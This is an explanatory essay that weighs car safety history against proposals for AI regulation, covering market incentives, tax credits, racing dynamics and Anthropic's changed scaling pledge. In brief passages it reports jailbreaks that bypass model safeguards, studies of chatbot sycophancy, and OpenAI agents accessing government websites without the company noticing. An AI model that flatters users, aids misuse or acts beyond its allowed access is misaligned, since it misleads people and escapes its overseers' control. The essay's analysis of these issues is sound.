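# Free markets and AI safety: the comparison with car safety regulation

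## How car safety became a matter of law

As governments work out how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) safe, an old dispute has returned over whether companies make dangerous products safer voluntarily or only when a law compels them. People who want binding rules for AI often point to cars. They argue that for decades American manufacturers sold vehicles whose design killed people in crashes they could have survived. Congress passed a safety law in 1966, and cars then became much safer. Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, a May 2026 blog essay about the technology industry, bluntly concludes that dangers of this kind are dealt with by regulation and not by markets.

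Some opponents of new AI laws hold that buyers, courts and insurers already push companies towards safety. Others accept rules but want sector-specific ones, with the existing regulator in each field writing the rules for AI used there. The road safety agency would deal with AI that drives, and the medicines agency with AI that reads X-rays. Much of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which people can use for many tasks their makers did not choose. One person may use a model to understand a prescription, and another may use the same model to write software.

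What the car law requires is less than many people suppose. No US official approves a new car model before it goes on sale.

### Decades without federal design rules

In 1965 Americans had 91 million vehicles on the road, and crashes killed 49,000 people. According to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022), motor vehicle accidents had by then killed 1.5 million people in the country since 1900. The federal government had issued safety rules for railways, aircraft and ships but left cars to the states, more than half of which had no law on vehicle inspection. Congress had made two narrow exceptions, a 1962 act on brake fluid and a 1963 act on seat belts. These set standards for the products when sold but did not require carmakers to install them.

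The industry, the police and most safety officials believed that the car itself was harmless, and that the way to prevent accidents was to engineer better roads, enforce traffic laws and educate drivers. Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader's 'Sack of Detroit'*, a history sceptical of the later campaign, credits this approach with an 80 per cent fall in deaths per mile between the early 1920s and the late 1950s. But Americans were driving more every year, and yearly deaths stayed between 34,000 and 39,000 throughout the 1950s.

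Physicians were the first to seriously challenge the consensus. In the mid-1950s, following earlier safety researchers, they began to divide each crash into two collisions. In the first, the car hits a ditch or another car. A fraction of a second later, the people inside hit the dashboard, the windscreen or the steering column, and this second collision injures them. Better car design could therefore prevent deaths even when drivers made mistakes, so the doctors asked for padded dashboards, steering columns that collapse under load, safety glass and better door latches.

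In 1956 Harold Katz, a Chicago lawyer, argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that manufacturers who failed to protect occupants from the second collision were negligent, and that injured people should sue them. Katz was appealing to liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, which lawsuits enforce after the harm has occurred. For example, a driver whose chest was crushed by a rigid steering column could ask a court to make the manufacturer pay for the injury.

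Buyers were badly placed to demand safer designs because they could not find out as much about a car's dangers as the manufacturer knew, a problem economists call information asymmetry. A customer in a showroom in 1960 could compare prices and styling but could not learn what the steering column would do in a collision at 30 miles an hour, which the manufacturer's engineers could find out by crashing a few cars.

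### Nader, General Motors and the Act of 1966

Abraham Ribicoff, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety on 22 March 1965. According to Quillette, most of the other senators on the panel stayed away for the first three days, as did the press, and witnesses from two federal departments testified that they saw no need for the federal government to do more. Ribicoff's unpaid adviser was a young lawyer named Ralph Nader, who was finishing a book on the subject.

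Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. He attacked the whole car industry but singled out General Motors' Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear suspension he blamed for making it roll over. Nader wrote that carmakers knew of cheap devices that would save lives but left them out for fear that talk of safety would make customers think of cars as dangerous. He also complained about how little General Motors spent on accident research. The company made a profit of $1.7 billion in 1964 and spent $1 million on outside research into accidents, according to *What Ralph Nader taught us about car safety* (Keller, 2017).

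The book drew little notice until it emerged that General Motors had hired private detectives to look into Nader's life. On 22 March 1966, a year after the first hearing, the company's president, James Roche, apologised to Ribicoff's subcommittee. He testified that the firm had ordered the investigation without his knowledge, according to Time's *The Spies Who Were Caught Cold*. Daugherty notes in an account for the History channel that the company maintained the inquiry was routine and said it had wanted to learn whether Nader represented people suing over the Corvair. The affair turned the book into a best-seller and made the bill hard to oppose.

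Popular accounts usually omit that, before Ribicoff's hearings began, Congress had authorised the agency that buys the federal government's cars to require padded dashboards, stronger windscreens and other safety equipment. If Quillette is right, carmakers complained but then adopted nearly all of the physicians' list for every car they sold. Supporters of free markets can cite this episode because a large customer changed the product before any regulator existed, but supporters of regulation can cite it too, because that customer was the state, acting on a mandate from Congress.

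President Lyndon Johnson's administration had proposed a slower law, with no new safety features required before the 1970 models, but Congress wanted more. Keller reports that the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that carmakers had long put styling that sold cars ahead of safety. The Senate passed its bill by 76 votes to 0, and the House followed on 17 August 1966 by 371 to 0, according to the University of Delaware Library. Johnson signed the bill on 9 September and told his audience that safety must be "a normal cost of doing business", according to the Levin Center. Henry Ford II, the head of Ford, later called many of the first standards unreasonable and technically unfeasible and warned that the company might have to close, as quoted by Keller.

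The U.S. Congress' *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* (1966) required the government to issue a first set of standards, based on existing ones, by 31 January 1967, and new and revised ones within the following year. The first Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) appeared in the government's official journal on 3 February 1967. The requirement to put belts in every new passenger car took effect on 1 January 1968, the date timelines commonly give for all the first standards. The standard for the belts themselves applied sooner, to belts made after 28 February 1967, as Haddon (1967), the first federal road safety chief, explained in *FMVSS Interpretation*, a letter to a seat belt trade body.

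The agency that issued the standards began as the National Traffic Safety Agency and has been the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) since 1970. It based the belt requirement on the laws of 32 states, as it later explained in reply to a question from a member of the public. Volvo began fitting belts by its own choice in 1959, which Third Bit mistakenly gives as the year of the first mandate, a Swedish law.

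### What a standard demands

A Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) is a performance standard, which sets the result a vehicle must achieve in a specified test and mostly leaves the manufacturer to decide how to build it. Congress required each standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. Anyone who would be harmed by a new standard can challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Once a federal standard is in force, no state may keep a different one for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance.

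*Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, shows what "objective" means in practice. In its main frontal crash test for belted drivers and passengers, the car runs straight into a fixed, rigid barrier at any speed up to 56 km/h (35 mph), with a dummy the size of an average man in each front outer seat. Sensors record what happens to each dummy's head, neck, chest and thighs over the next 300 milliseconds. No reading may exceed its limit, and every part of the dummy must stay inside the passenger compartment.

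A car passes the test for head injury if its score is no higher than 700. To calculate the score, engineers measure the acceleration at the head's centre of gravity in multiples of gravity, or g. They take the average over any stretch of the crash up to 15 milliseconds long, raise it to the power of 2.5 and multiply by the length of the stretch in seconds. The score is the highest result from any stretch. A steady 74 g for the full 15 milliseconds gives about 700. Because of the exponent, doubling the acceleration over the same stretch multiplies the score by nearly six, so a hard blow scores far higher than a gentle slowing.

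*New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Frontal Barrier Impact Test* (Jadallah, 2023) reports how one vehicle performed in a crash at just over 56 km/h. NHTSA paid for the test to inform buyers rather than to enforce the law, but the crash and measurements are similar enough to those in the legal test to show how the legal limits work.

| Reading on the driver dummy | Limit in Standard 208 | 2023 Hyundai Santa Cruz |
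|---|---|---|
| Head injury score | 700 | 217 |
| Chest acceleration | 60 g | 45 g |
| Chest compression | 63 mm | 22 mm |
| Neck injury score | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Force along the thigh (worse leg) | 10,008 newtons | 727 newtons |

The Hyundai met every requirement comfortably, as one would expect when a rule sets a minimum. A buyer can therefore learn little from a pass about which of two legal cars is safer.

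Standard 208 specifies equipment as well as performance. In the early 1970s it let carmakers choose among three ways to comply, two that relied on seat belts and one that protected occupants without any action on their part. Since September 1997 it has required a specific device, the airbag, at both front outer seats of every new passenger car.

Standards also become outdated. Some still assume a human driver with manual controls, which hinders self-driving vehicles. On 3 June 2026 NHTSA published 14 final rules to remove obsolete text, according to the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). NHTSA kept the frontal crash test, and one of the 14 rules exempts cars that meet it from an older standard on how far the steering column may move backwards in a crash (NHTSA, 2026).

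### From the factory to the recall

Once a standard exists, the maker certifies its own vehicles. It attaches a permanent label to each one certifying that the vehicle meets every applicable standard, and may then sell it. The law requires the maker to use "reasonable care" before doing so. According to SEMA, a trade body for makers of vehicle parts and accessories, engineering analysis or computer simulation can be enough, without a crash test. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025) states that the agency neither approves nor certifies any vehicle.

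The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers, considers "self-certification", the usual name for this arrangement, misleading because the government checks the cars afterwards. Under a programme that has run since 1968, NHTSA picks a sample of models each year, buys them from ordinary dealers and sends them to independent laboratories. It buys from dealers because a maker that supplied the test car could prepare it for the test. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a description of the office in charge, explains what happens when a car fails. The maker may inspect the car, check the calibration of the instruments and question the laboratory's staff. If the agency still believes that the car breaks the standard, it presses for a recall. If the maker refuses, the case can go to a public hearing and then a formal decision.

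A recall is the maker's legal duty to fix a fault in products it has already sold. The duty applies to any safety defect, including one that nobody foresaw and that is not covered by any standard, and a maker who discovers such a defect has to report it. In 1966 the U.S. Congress required makers to write to owners by certified mail, describe the defect, assess the risk and explain the repair, but it did not require them to repair the owners' cars. They did have to buy back or repair cars that dealers had not yet sold. Congress later added a duty to provide owners with a remedy.

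The Act also kept a role for the courts, because Congress included a clause that leaves a maker open to a common law suit even if it complies with every federal standard. The American system therefore combines a legal minimum before sale with inspection, recalls and liability after it, so its results do not prove that either rules or lawsuits work on their own.

### How aircraft and drugs differ

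Aircraft designs and new drugs need a regulator's approval before the first sale. An aircraft maker submits its design to the Federal Aviation Administration and cannot deliver airliners for passenger service until the agency has certified the design. Many countries outside the United States similarly require a public authority to approve each new type of car.

Third Bit compares the Corvair with thalidomide, a case that shows how much it can matter whether a product needs approval before it is sold. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist at the US Food and Drug Administration, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in West Germany were already prescribing to pregnant women for morning sickness. Kelsey found the safety data thin and asked for more. The manufacturer pressed her repeatedly, and each time she declined to approve the drug. By 1961 doctors in Germany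 and Australia had linked it to severe birth defects, which affected at least 10,000 children in the countries that had allowed its sale but which the United States largely avoided. Under the rules that apply to cars, the company would have declared the drug safe, sold it, and recalled it after the injuries became known.

Requiring approval before sale also makes people wait for products that turn out to be harmless. Congress chose the lighter system for cars, so an argument from cars to AI is, strictly speaking, an argument for published tests, the maker's own declaration of compliance and checks after release. Requiring an AI company to get a licence before it releases a model would follow the example of drug regulation.

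### Ratings on top of the law

The stars and grades in car advertisements come from voluntary rating programmes, which are separate from the legal standards. NHTSA runs one, for which it crashed the Hyundai, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, runs the other well-known one. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, three insurance associations founded the institute in 1959, and it began publishing crash ratings in 1995. The institute has always had close ties to government regulators. William Haddon, who wrote the 1967 letter about seat belts, left government and became its president in 1969. But a carmaker that earns a poor rating breaks no law and can keep selling the car. Ratings influence carmakers only through buyers, by giving them some of the information that the showroom customer of 1960 lacked.

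Buyers consult ratings mainly to protect themselves and their passengers. But researchers at IIHS found that vehicles with tall or blunt front ends are more likely to kill the pedestrians they strike than vehicles with low, sloping ones. This added risk to pedestrians is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the sale.

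## The case that markets and existing law are enough

Crash ratings influence carmakers by influencing car buyers, and many opponents of new AI laws expect customers to discipline AI companies in the same way. A bank whose chatbot invents an interest rate loses money and goodwill, so it will pay more for a model that rarely invents things. A supplier whose model fails in public loses business to its rivals. When one company finds a way to prevent a type of failure, the others copy it to keep up. People who are still cheated or injured can sue under the general law on fraud, negligence or discrimination, which applies whether or not AI is involved. Nobody has to predict what will go wrong, because companies learn from their customers and judges from the cases they hear.

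### What AI customers pay for

Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks the market already rewards safety. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she said in WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* (2025). Anthropic reports its models' limits and the "jailbreaks" that bypass their safeguards, and Amodei compared this to a carmaker releasing its crash tests. Footage of a dummy flying through a car window is alarming, but buyers may be more inclined to choose the car if they learn that the maker then improved it.

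A crash-test dummy, however, represents the buyer or the buyer's family. When somebody jailbreaks a model to write malicious software, the victim usually has no connection to the supplier or its paying customers. A business may pay well for a model that doesn't embarrass it in front of clients, but nothing extra for one that refuses to help a criminal attack a hospital.

Advertising safety can also backfire. Nader accused carmakers of avoiding the subject for fear of scaring buyers. Airlines had the same fear, according to Fortune (2026), and kept mountains, night flights and maintenance work out of their advertisements because each might make people think of a crash.

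The best evidence that customers restrain AI companies comes from a study of flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Some first consulted an ordinary chatbot and others one told to flatter more. People rated the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. They also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more flattery over time, although many people worry that companies will make their models ever more flattering because users enjoy it.

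But the ordinary chatbot still gave users 63 per cent more arguments for what they were already inclined to do than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that today's models may already flatter people about as much as people like. If so, competition would keep flattery at the level customers prefer, which may not be the level that serves them best. Flattery is also an easy case for the market, because the person it might mislead is the customer.

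Customers do not reliably use the supplier they trust most. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Among people who ranked both assistants being compared, 59 per cent trusted Claude more than OpenAI's ChatGPT, and 66 per cent trusted it more than Google's Gemini. Yet only 7 per cent of users had Claude as their main assistant, against 58 per cent for ChatGPT and 25 per cent for Gemini. This may be partly because people learn whom to trust only by using the product. Of those who knew of Claude but did not use it, 41 per cent put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 per cent of its users.

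Zou, who works for the software company Profound, also asked people to choose between imaginary subscriptions. They valued a promise that no human would read their conversations at $11.20 a month, more than any other feature. That substantial sum supports the claim that people will pay for protection. None of the subscriptions protected anyone other than the subscriber, so the experiment did not measure what users would pay to protect others.

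Customers can also switch quickly when a product disappoints. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which was a slowdown for the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown to a period when its models compared poorly with those of its rivals. If that is right, customers reacted within months, but they were reacting to how useful the models were rather than how safe they were.

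The US government, a very large customer, has even punished a supplier for keeping its safeguards. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic now warns investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

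Rivals may copy safety practices that work. Anthropic was the first developer to publish a "responsible scaling policy", its own rules for handling the risks of more powerful models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer that he had hoped others would follow, Fortune reported in August 2025, and other leading developers did later publish similar policies. But publishing a policy is inexpensive, and a company that copies expensive precautions may fall behind its competitors. UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's policy school, describes an economic model of competing AI developers in which firms cannot spend on safety what they spend on moving faster. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work makes this harder to bear, Fortune reported.

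### Chisholm's five considerations

*Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (Chisholm, 2026) gives five reasons to go slowly on new rules. Chisholm wrote the essay for the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market organisation.

Chisholm begins by noting that printing, photography, films, cars and aeroplanes all frightened people at first. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, has charted how such fears rise from indifference to hysteria and then fade, as people deal with the risks and get used to the technology. Chisholm says fear of AI is still rising. Many feared harms never arrive, he argues, and few people foresee the real ones, so rules written in advance tend to miss them. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is a recent example. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82 per cent expected AI advice to push people further towards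 what they were already inclined to do. Instead, it drew people with opposite inclinations closer together. R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026) makes a similar but looser argument, based on failed predictions of the end of the world.

Cars fit the pattern poorly. By the 1950s people had become used to the danger and lost their early fear of cars, although crashes were still killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. The alarm about AI also comes partly from those who sell it. Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Dario Amodei has put the chance that it destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent.

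Chisholm also argues that risks get more attention than benefits. Journalists report faked videos and lost jobs, but nobody notices the tumour that an algorithm caught early. It is fair to ask anyone weighing up AI to correct for this, but harms can go unnoticed too. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the securities regulator months earlier. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the company had not noticed.

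Regulators have skewed incentives as well. Officials face hearings and headlines if they approve a drug that kills someone, but if they delay a drug that would have saved people, no one can identify the victims. Chisholm sees the same caution in the rules for drones. The Federal Aviation Administration requires operators to keep their drones within sight unless they get a waiver. It proposed a rule to relax this in 2025, but the rule had not taken effect when he wrote. Medicines that drones could deliver are sent by slower means.

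To explain why such rules survive, Chisholm cites the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small, organised groups usually defeat large, scattered ones. For Chisholm, the organised groups are safety agencies, campaigners and industry giants, and the scattered group is everyone who would gain from faster innovation. Olson's reasoning applies at least as well in the opposite direction. A few rich AI companies have much to lose from strict rules, while the people a rare disaster would hurt are numerous and do not know who they are.

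Rules can also cause unintended harm. Chisholm mentions the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that people in safer cars drove more aggressively. He adds that excessive regulation of nuclear power, one of the safest sources per unit of electricity, keeps dirtier fossil fuels burning. The nuclear example is serious because air pollution kills people, even though no regulator has to answer for those deaths. But nuclear plants achieved their safety record under the strict rules he criticises, so we cannot infer from it how safe they would have been under looser ones.

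Chisholm's last point, which he considers the most important, is that AI has no exemption from the laws that apply to everyone, so lawmakers need not foresee every harm. Statutes on civil rights, housing and lending cover algorithms that choose whom to hire or lend to. Antitrust law forbids price-fixing whether it is done through software or in person, and the Federal Trade Commission pursues companies that make deceptive claims about AI. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada negligent after its chatbot invented a refund policy, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Chisholm argues that companies have good reason to prevent harm because they must pay for the harm they cause, and that thousands of judges working on real disputes will learn more than one legislature guessing in advance.

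Existing law works best in cases like the Air Canada one, where the passenger knew who had misled him, had dealt directly with that company and could prove what the chatbot wrote. But a patient whose hospital shuts down after an anonymous cyberattack may never learn whether the attackers used AI, or whose AI it was. Some of the laws on Chisholm's list also don't protect the general public. Securities law, for example, protects investors, and Anthropic's prospectus reflects this. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else.

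Chisholm would allow rules before anyone is hurt, provided lawmakers name the specific danger, show why current law falls short and fit the remedy to it. Frazier (2026), in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, similarly wants new governance limited to clear market failures and to cases where legal uncertainty holds back important development. Someone who wants to stop frontier models from helping people make biological weapons could accept Chisholm's conditions and claim to meet them. Their disagreement with Chisholm would then be about the evidence for that danger and whether the threat of a lawsuit is enough to prevent it.

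### Rules that keep competitors out

Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff whose cost would bankrupt a start-up, so a strict rule may suit them. They may also gain influence over the officials who enforce it, which political scientists call regulatory capture. In The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the conservative commentator Erick Erickson gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which American routes and approved no new major carriers in 40 years.

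Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies depend on, suspects something similar in AI. He said in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) that some companies hope for "regulations to their advantage". He named none, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both pressed Washington to take the risks of advanced models seriously. The timing also invites suspicion. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American developers are issuing warnings just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download, erode their commercial edge. Critics of big business share the worry. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the developers' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, though they still want structured talks on safety.

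Dario Amodei denies wanting to control the industry. Whatever his motives, a warning can be true even if the company that gives it profits from it. Huang also has an interest in the debate, since Nvidia sells more chips when more companies build models. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, accepts that regulatory capture is a danger but concludes that the government should regulate without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

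The argument from capture is much stronger against licences for AI models than against standards like those for cars. Licensing can let officials turn a company away at their discretion, as the aeronautics board could with airlines. Under a car safety standard, any maker whose vehicle passes the published test may sell it. The argument still has some force against standards, since a small company must spread the cost of testing over fewer sales.

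Another response to capture is to let the industry regulate itself openly. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, accepts that AI needs regulating but argues that nobody in government can work out how. It proposes a private body with powers granted by Congress, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies moved partway towards self-regulation by signing a voluntary commitment at the White House. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also from Cato, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a positive step in many ways. Görgen objects that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties.

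Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), also wants a way to ensure that the companies decide in the public interest. Aram Gavoor, the law professor City Journal relies on as its authority, writes that companies regulate themselves partly to prevent government intervention. If he is right, self-regulation works better when a law is a real possibility, and promising never to pass one would weaken it.

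### Red flags, crosswalks and seat belts

Howell (2024), a sceptic of AI laws, begins *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, with the red-flag laws of the nineteenth century. In parts of Europe and the United States, a man had to walk ahead of every car waving a red flag, which held the car to walking pace and removed its main advantage over a horse. Howell argues that the authorities were thinking of runaway carriages, although a trained driver had more control over a car than over a frightened horse. The rule delayed the benefits of cars and gave people a false sense of security when they needed to learn how to behave around fast traffic. She fears that AI regulators are also basing their precautions on older technologies.

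The history fits her point about borrowed precautions even better than she suggests. Parliament wrote Britain's red-flag law in 1865 for steam engines on the roads, two decades before the first practical petrol cars. But it exempted light vehicles in 1896, before cars were common. The episode is therefore good evidence that early rules can be foolish, but weaker evidence that they do lasting damage. It is also of little use for judging crash standards, which do not limit how fast anyone may drive.

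Huang told the Associated Press in June 2026 that society will adapt to AI as it did to early cars (Boak, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says society needs ‘new social norms’*). He said people once portrayed cars as killers of children, then built sidewalks and crosswalks and stopped children from playing in the street, where he himself played growing up.

Adaptation of this kind saved lives. But American officials relied on much the same approach before 1966, and the steering column stayed as it was. Sidewalks and crosswalks also come from public spending and traffic law rather than from the market, and the new norms made children give up the street to drivers. In the same interview, Huang himself stressed that AI needs government rules and safety standards.

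Jon Decker, who runs the Viante Foundation, argued in a 2023 column for RealClearMarkets that safety comes from trial and error. He wrote that the government could never have invented the Model T or the modern seat belt, and that rules that make companies spend time placating officials will delay AI's equivalent of the seat belt. He also cites air travel, now extremely safe, as a success for innovation.

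As Decker says, a Volvo engineer designed the modern seat belt, but regulators required carmakers to fit it. Their performance standards left most of the engineering to the companies. By Decker's own dates, trial and error took about five decades to get from the Model T to that belt. Air travel is an awkward example for him because an American airliner needs government approval before it can carry passengers.

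### Rewards in place of mandates

Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, wants the government to use rewards to make safety profitable for AI companies, rather than leave safety to the market or mandate it. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) recalls that carmakers in the 1950s believed safety did not sell and that Volvo proved them wrong. Congress might accept such rewards while it has little appetite for mandates.

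The most direct reward Arbel proposes is a tax credit for safety research. At a rate of 20 per cent, for example, a company that spent $10 million on such research would owe $2 million less in tax. His model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a credit for working on rare diseases they had neglected. Those companies were already rich, as the leading AI developers are, but the credit changed how they spent additional money. He thinks AI companies need a similar incentive. He writes that OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured at the time, but gave it 1 or 2 per cent.

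Safety research is hard to tell from ordinary product development, because a more capable model often scores better on safety tests too. Arbel replies that companies already invest so heavily in capability that diverting a modest subsidy to it would make no sense. This doesn't address the simpler problem of a company relabeling work it would have done anyway to collect the credit. He and a co-author propose audits to prevent abuse, but much would depend on how good the auditors were.

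A second credit would go to customers. A business that bought AI services from a supplier with a safety certificate might get back 10 per cent of the price. If it spent $100,000 a year, an uncertified rival would have to offer the same service for less than $90,000 to win the contract. The credit would also give foreign developers a reason to seek a certificate, as US tax breaks for energy-efficient products did for foreign appliance makers. A certificate could cover safeguards against misuse, which customers otherwise have little reason to pay for. But a 10 per cent discount may not persuade a business to switch from a model it can download for free.

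Arbel would also use government purchasing to encourage safety. Under an "AI Safety Charter", companies with a strong safety record would get priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. He points to the federal programme that used the promise of government purchases to speed up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. There is a precedent in car safety too, since the federal government required padded dashboards in the cars it bought before 1966. But purchasing power promotes safety only if the government uses it for that purpose, and in its dispute with Anthropic the government used it to press for fewer restrictions.

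Companies may hesitate to pay for safety research if their competitors can use the results for free. Arbel would let them patent their discoveries if they license them to everyone on fair terms at a modest royalty. The inventor would earn something and the method would still spread. Volvo gave its belt design away, but Arbel does not expect every company to do the same.

Finally, Arbel would offer prestige. The president would award a medal for AI safety to perhaps three organisations a year, provided they published some of their methods, and a public leaderboard would show who first solved recognised safety problems. Arbel cites a federal workplace safety scheme whose members may fly a special flag and have injury rates about 50 per cent below their industry's average. Since employers must meet the scheme's standards to join, some of that gap probably existed before they joined. He also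 says that companies cannot reliably fake prestige, but a leaderboard based on today's tests could reward the most capable model instead of the safest.

*Racing to Safety* (2026), a companion law article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, undercuts the claim that the market is already doing enough. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write that AI developers spend tens or even hundreds of dollars on capability for every dollar they spend on safety, because developers keep the rewards while society bears the gravest risks. They call this a market failure, which is what Frazier says new governance should address. Their proposal includes a penalty as well as tax benefits, because unsafe developers would have to give the benefits back.

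"We do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI," Arbel admits. This is a problem for safety mandates, since Congress could require seat belts only because a working belt existed. It is also a problem for his own customer credit and purchasing charter, which need a reliable way to tell safe systems from unsafe ones. He suggests starting with common-sense criteria and revising them once or twice a year. The research credit depends less on such a test because it pays people to look for safety technology that works. If they find it, Arbel expects that rewards alone may not persuade every company to use it, and that courts and regulators could then treat its use as part of the reasonable care the law requires.

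## The case that AI needs binding safety rules, as cars did

Companies are free to decline rewards. If one developer ignores Arbel's tax credits and releases a dangerous model, its rivals' precautions will not protect the people it harms. Supporters of binding rules therefore want a minimum that applies to everyone, and cars are their favourite precedent. They rarely set out the steps of the comparison, which go roughly like this:

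1. Buyers cannot see how dangerous a product is, so they will not pay extra for a safer one.
2. A company that spends time or money on safety therefore loses ground to less careful rivals.
3. American carmakers neglected safety for these reasons until the law changed in 1966.
4. AI companies are in the same position as the carmakers were, in the respects that matter.

Conclusion: AI companies will neglect safety until binding rules apply to all of them.

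History supports the first premise for cars, since a buyer in 1960 could not find out what the steering column would do in a crash. By contrast, a bank can try a chatbot on thousands of its own questions before signing a contract. But it cannot easily find out how much the same model would help a stranger plan a cyberattack, and it has little reason to ask.

Cars offer less support than people assume for the second premise, that competition punishes careful companies. The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that carmakers put styling ahead of safety because styling sold cars. But General Motors neglected safety even though it was rich enough to pay for better steering columns without losing its place to a rival. The claim that competition punishes careful AI companies therefore needs evidence from the AI industry.

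The third premise is broadly true, although carmakers adopted most of the physicians' list before the first federal standards took effect, once the government required it in the cars it bought. How many lives the law then saved is a separate question. The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which has an obvious weakness. Engineers in 1966 could measure what a crash did to a body, but AI developers have no agreed tests of that kind.

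### Two companies and a shortcut

A small example shows how competition could put a careful company at a disadvantage. Two AI companies, A and B, each decide whether to test a new model carefully or rush it out. The table shows their profits, using invented figures.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| **A rushes** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | Each earns 6, and outsiders are harmed |

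A earns more by rushing, whatever B does. If B is careful, A earns 14 by rushing and 10 by taking care. If B rushes, A earns 6 by rushing and 4 by taking care. B faces the same choice, so both rush and earn 6, although each would have earned 10 if both had taken care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The harm to outsiders, however large, does not affect the outcome because neither company pays for it.

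Suppose a law fines any company that rushes, and the fine is 5. Rushing against a careful rival then earns 9 instead of 14, which is less than the 10 from taking care. Rushing against a rival that also rushes earns 1, which is less than the 4 from taking care. Both companies therefore take care, each earns 10, and neither pays the fine. A fine of 3 would be too small, because a company could still earn 11 by rushing while its rival took care. Enforcement matters as much as the size of the fine, because a company that expects regulators to catch it one time in three will treat a fine of 9 as if it were 3.

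Customers could have the same effect. If they can tell which company was careful, they might move business worth 5 to it from the one that rushed. A company that rushed alone would then earn 9, less than the 10 it could have earned by taking care, and its careful rival would earn 9 instead of 4. Both would take care without any law. These numbers illustrate Daniela Amodei's view of the market. The argument fails if customers cannot see the difference, or if they care too little about it to move that much business, as may happen when the victims are strangers.

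Companies also release models year after year, which gives them another reason to hold back. A company that rushes earns 14 instead of 10 in the first year. If its rival responds by rushing every year from then on, the company earns only 6 a year, for a three-year total of 26 instead of 30. Two companies that can watch each other may therefore stay careful without help from the law or their customers. This is unlikely if neither can see how the other tests its models, or if a single year's lead wins the market for good.

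### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic has tried being careful regardless of what its rivals do. According to Futurism, it promised in 2023 to stop training an AI system, and not to deploy it, if the company could not guarantee proper safeguards. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

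The policy attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that he saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone unless regulators acted.

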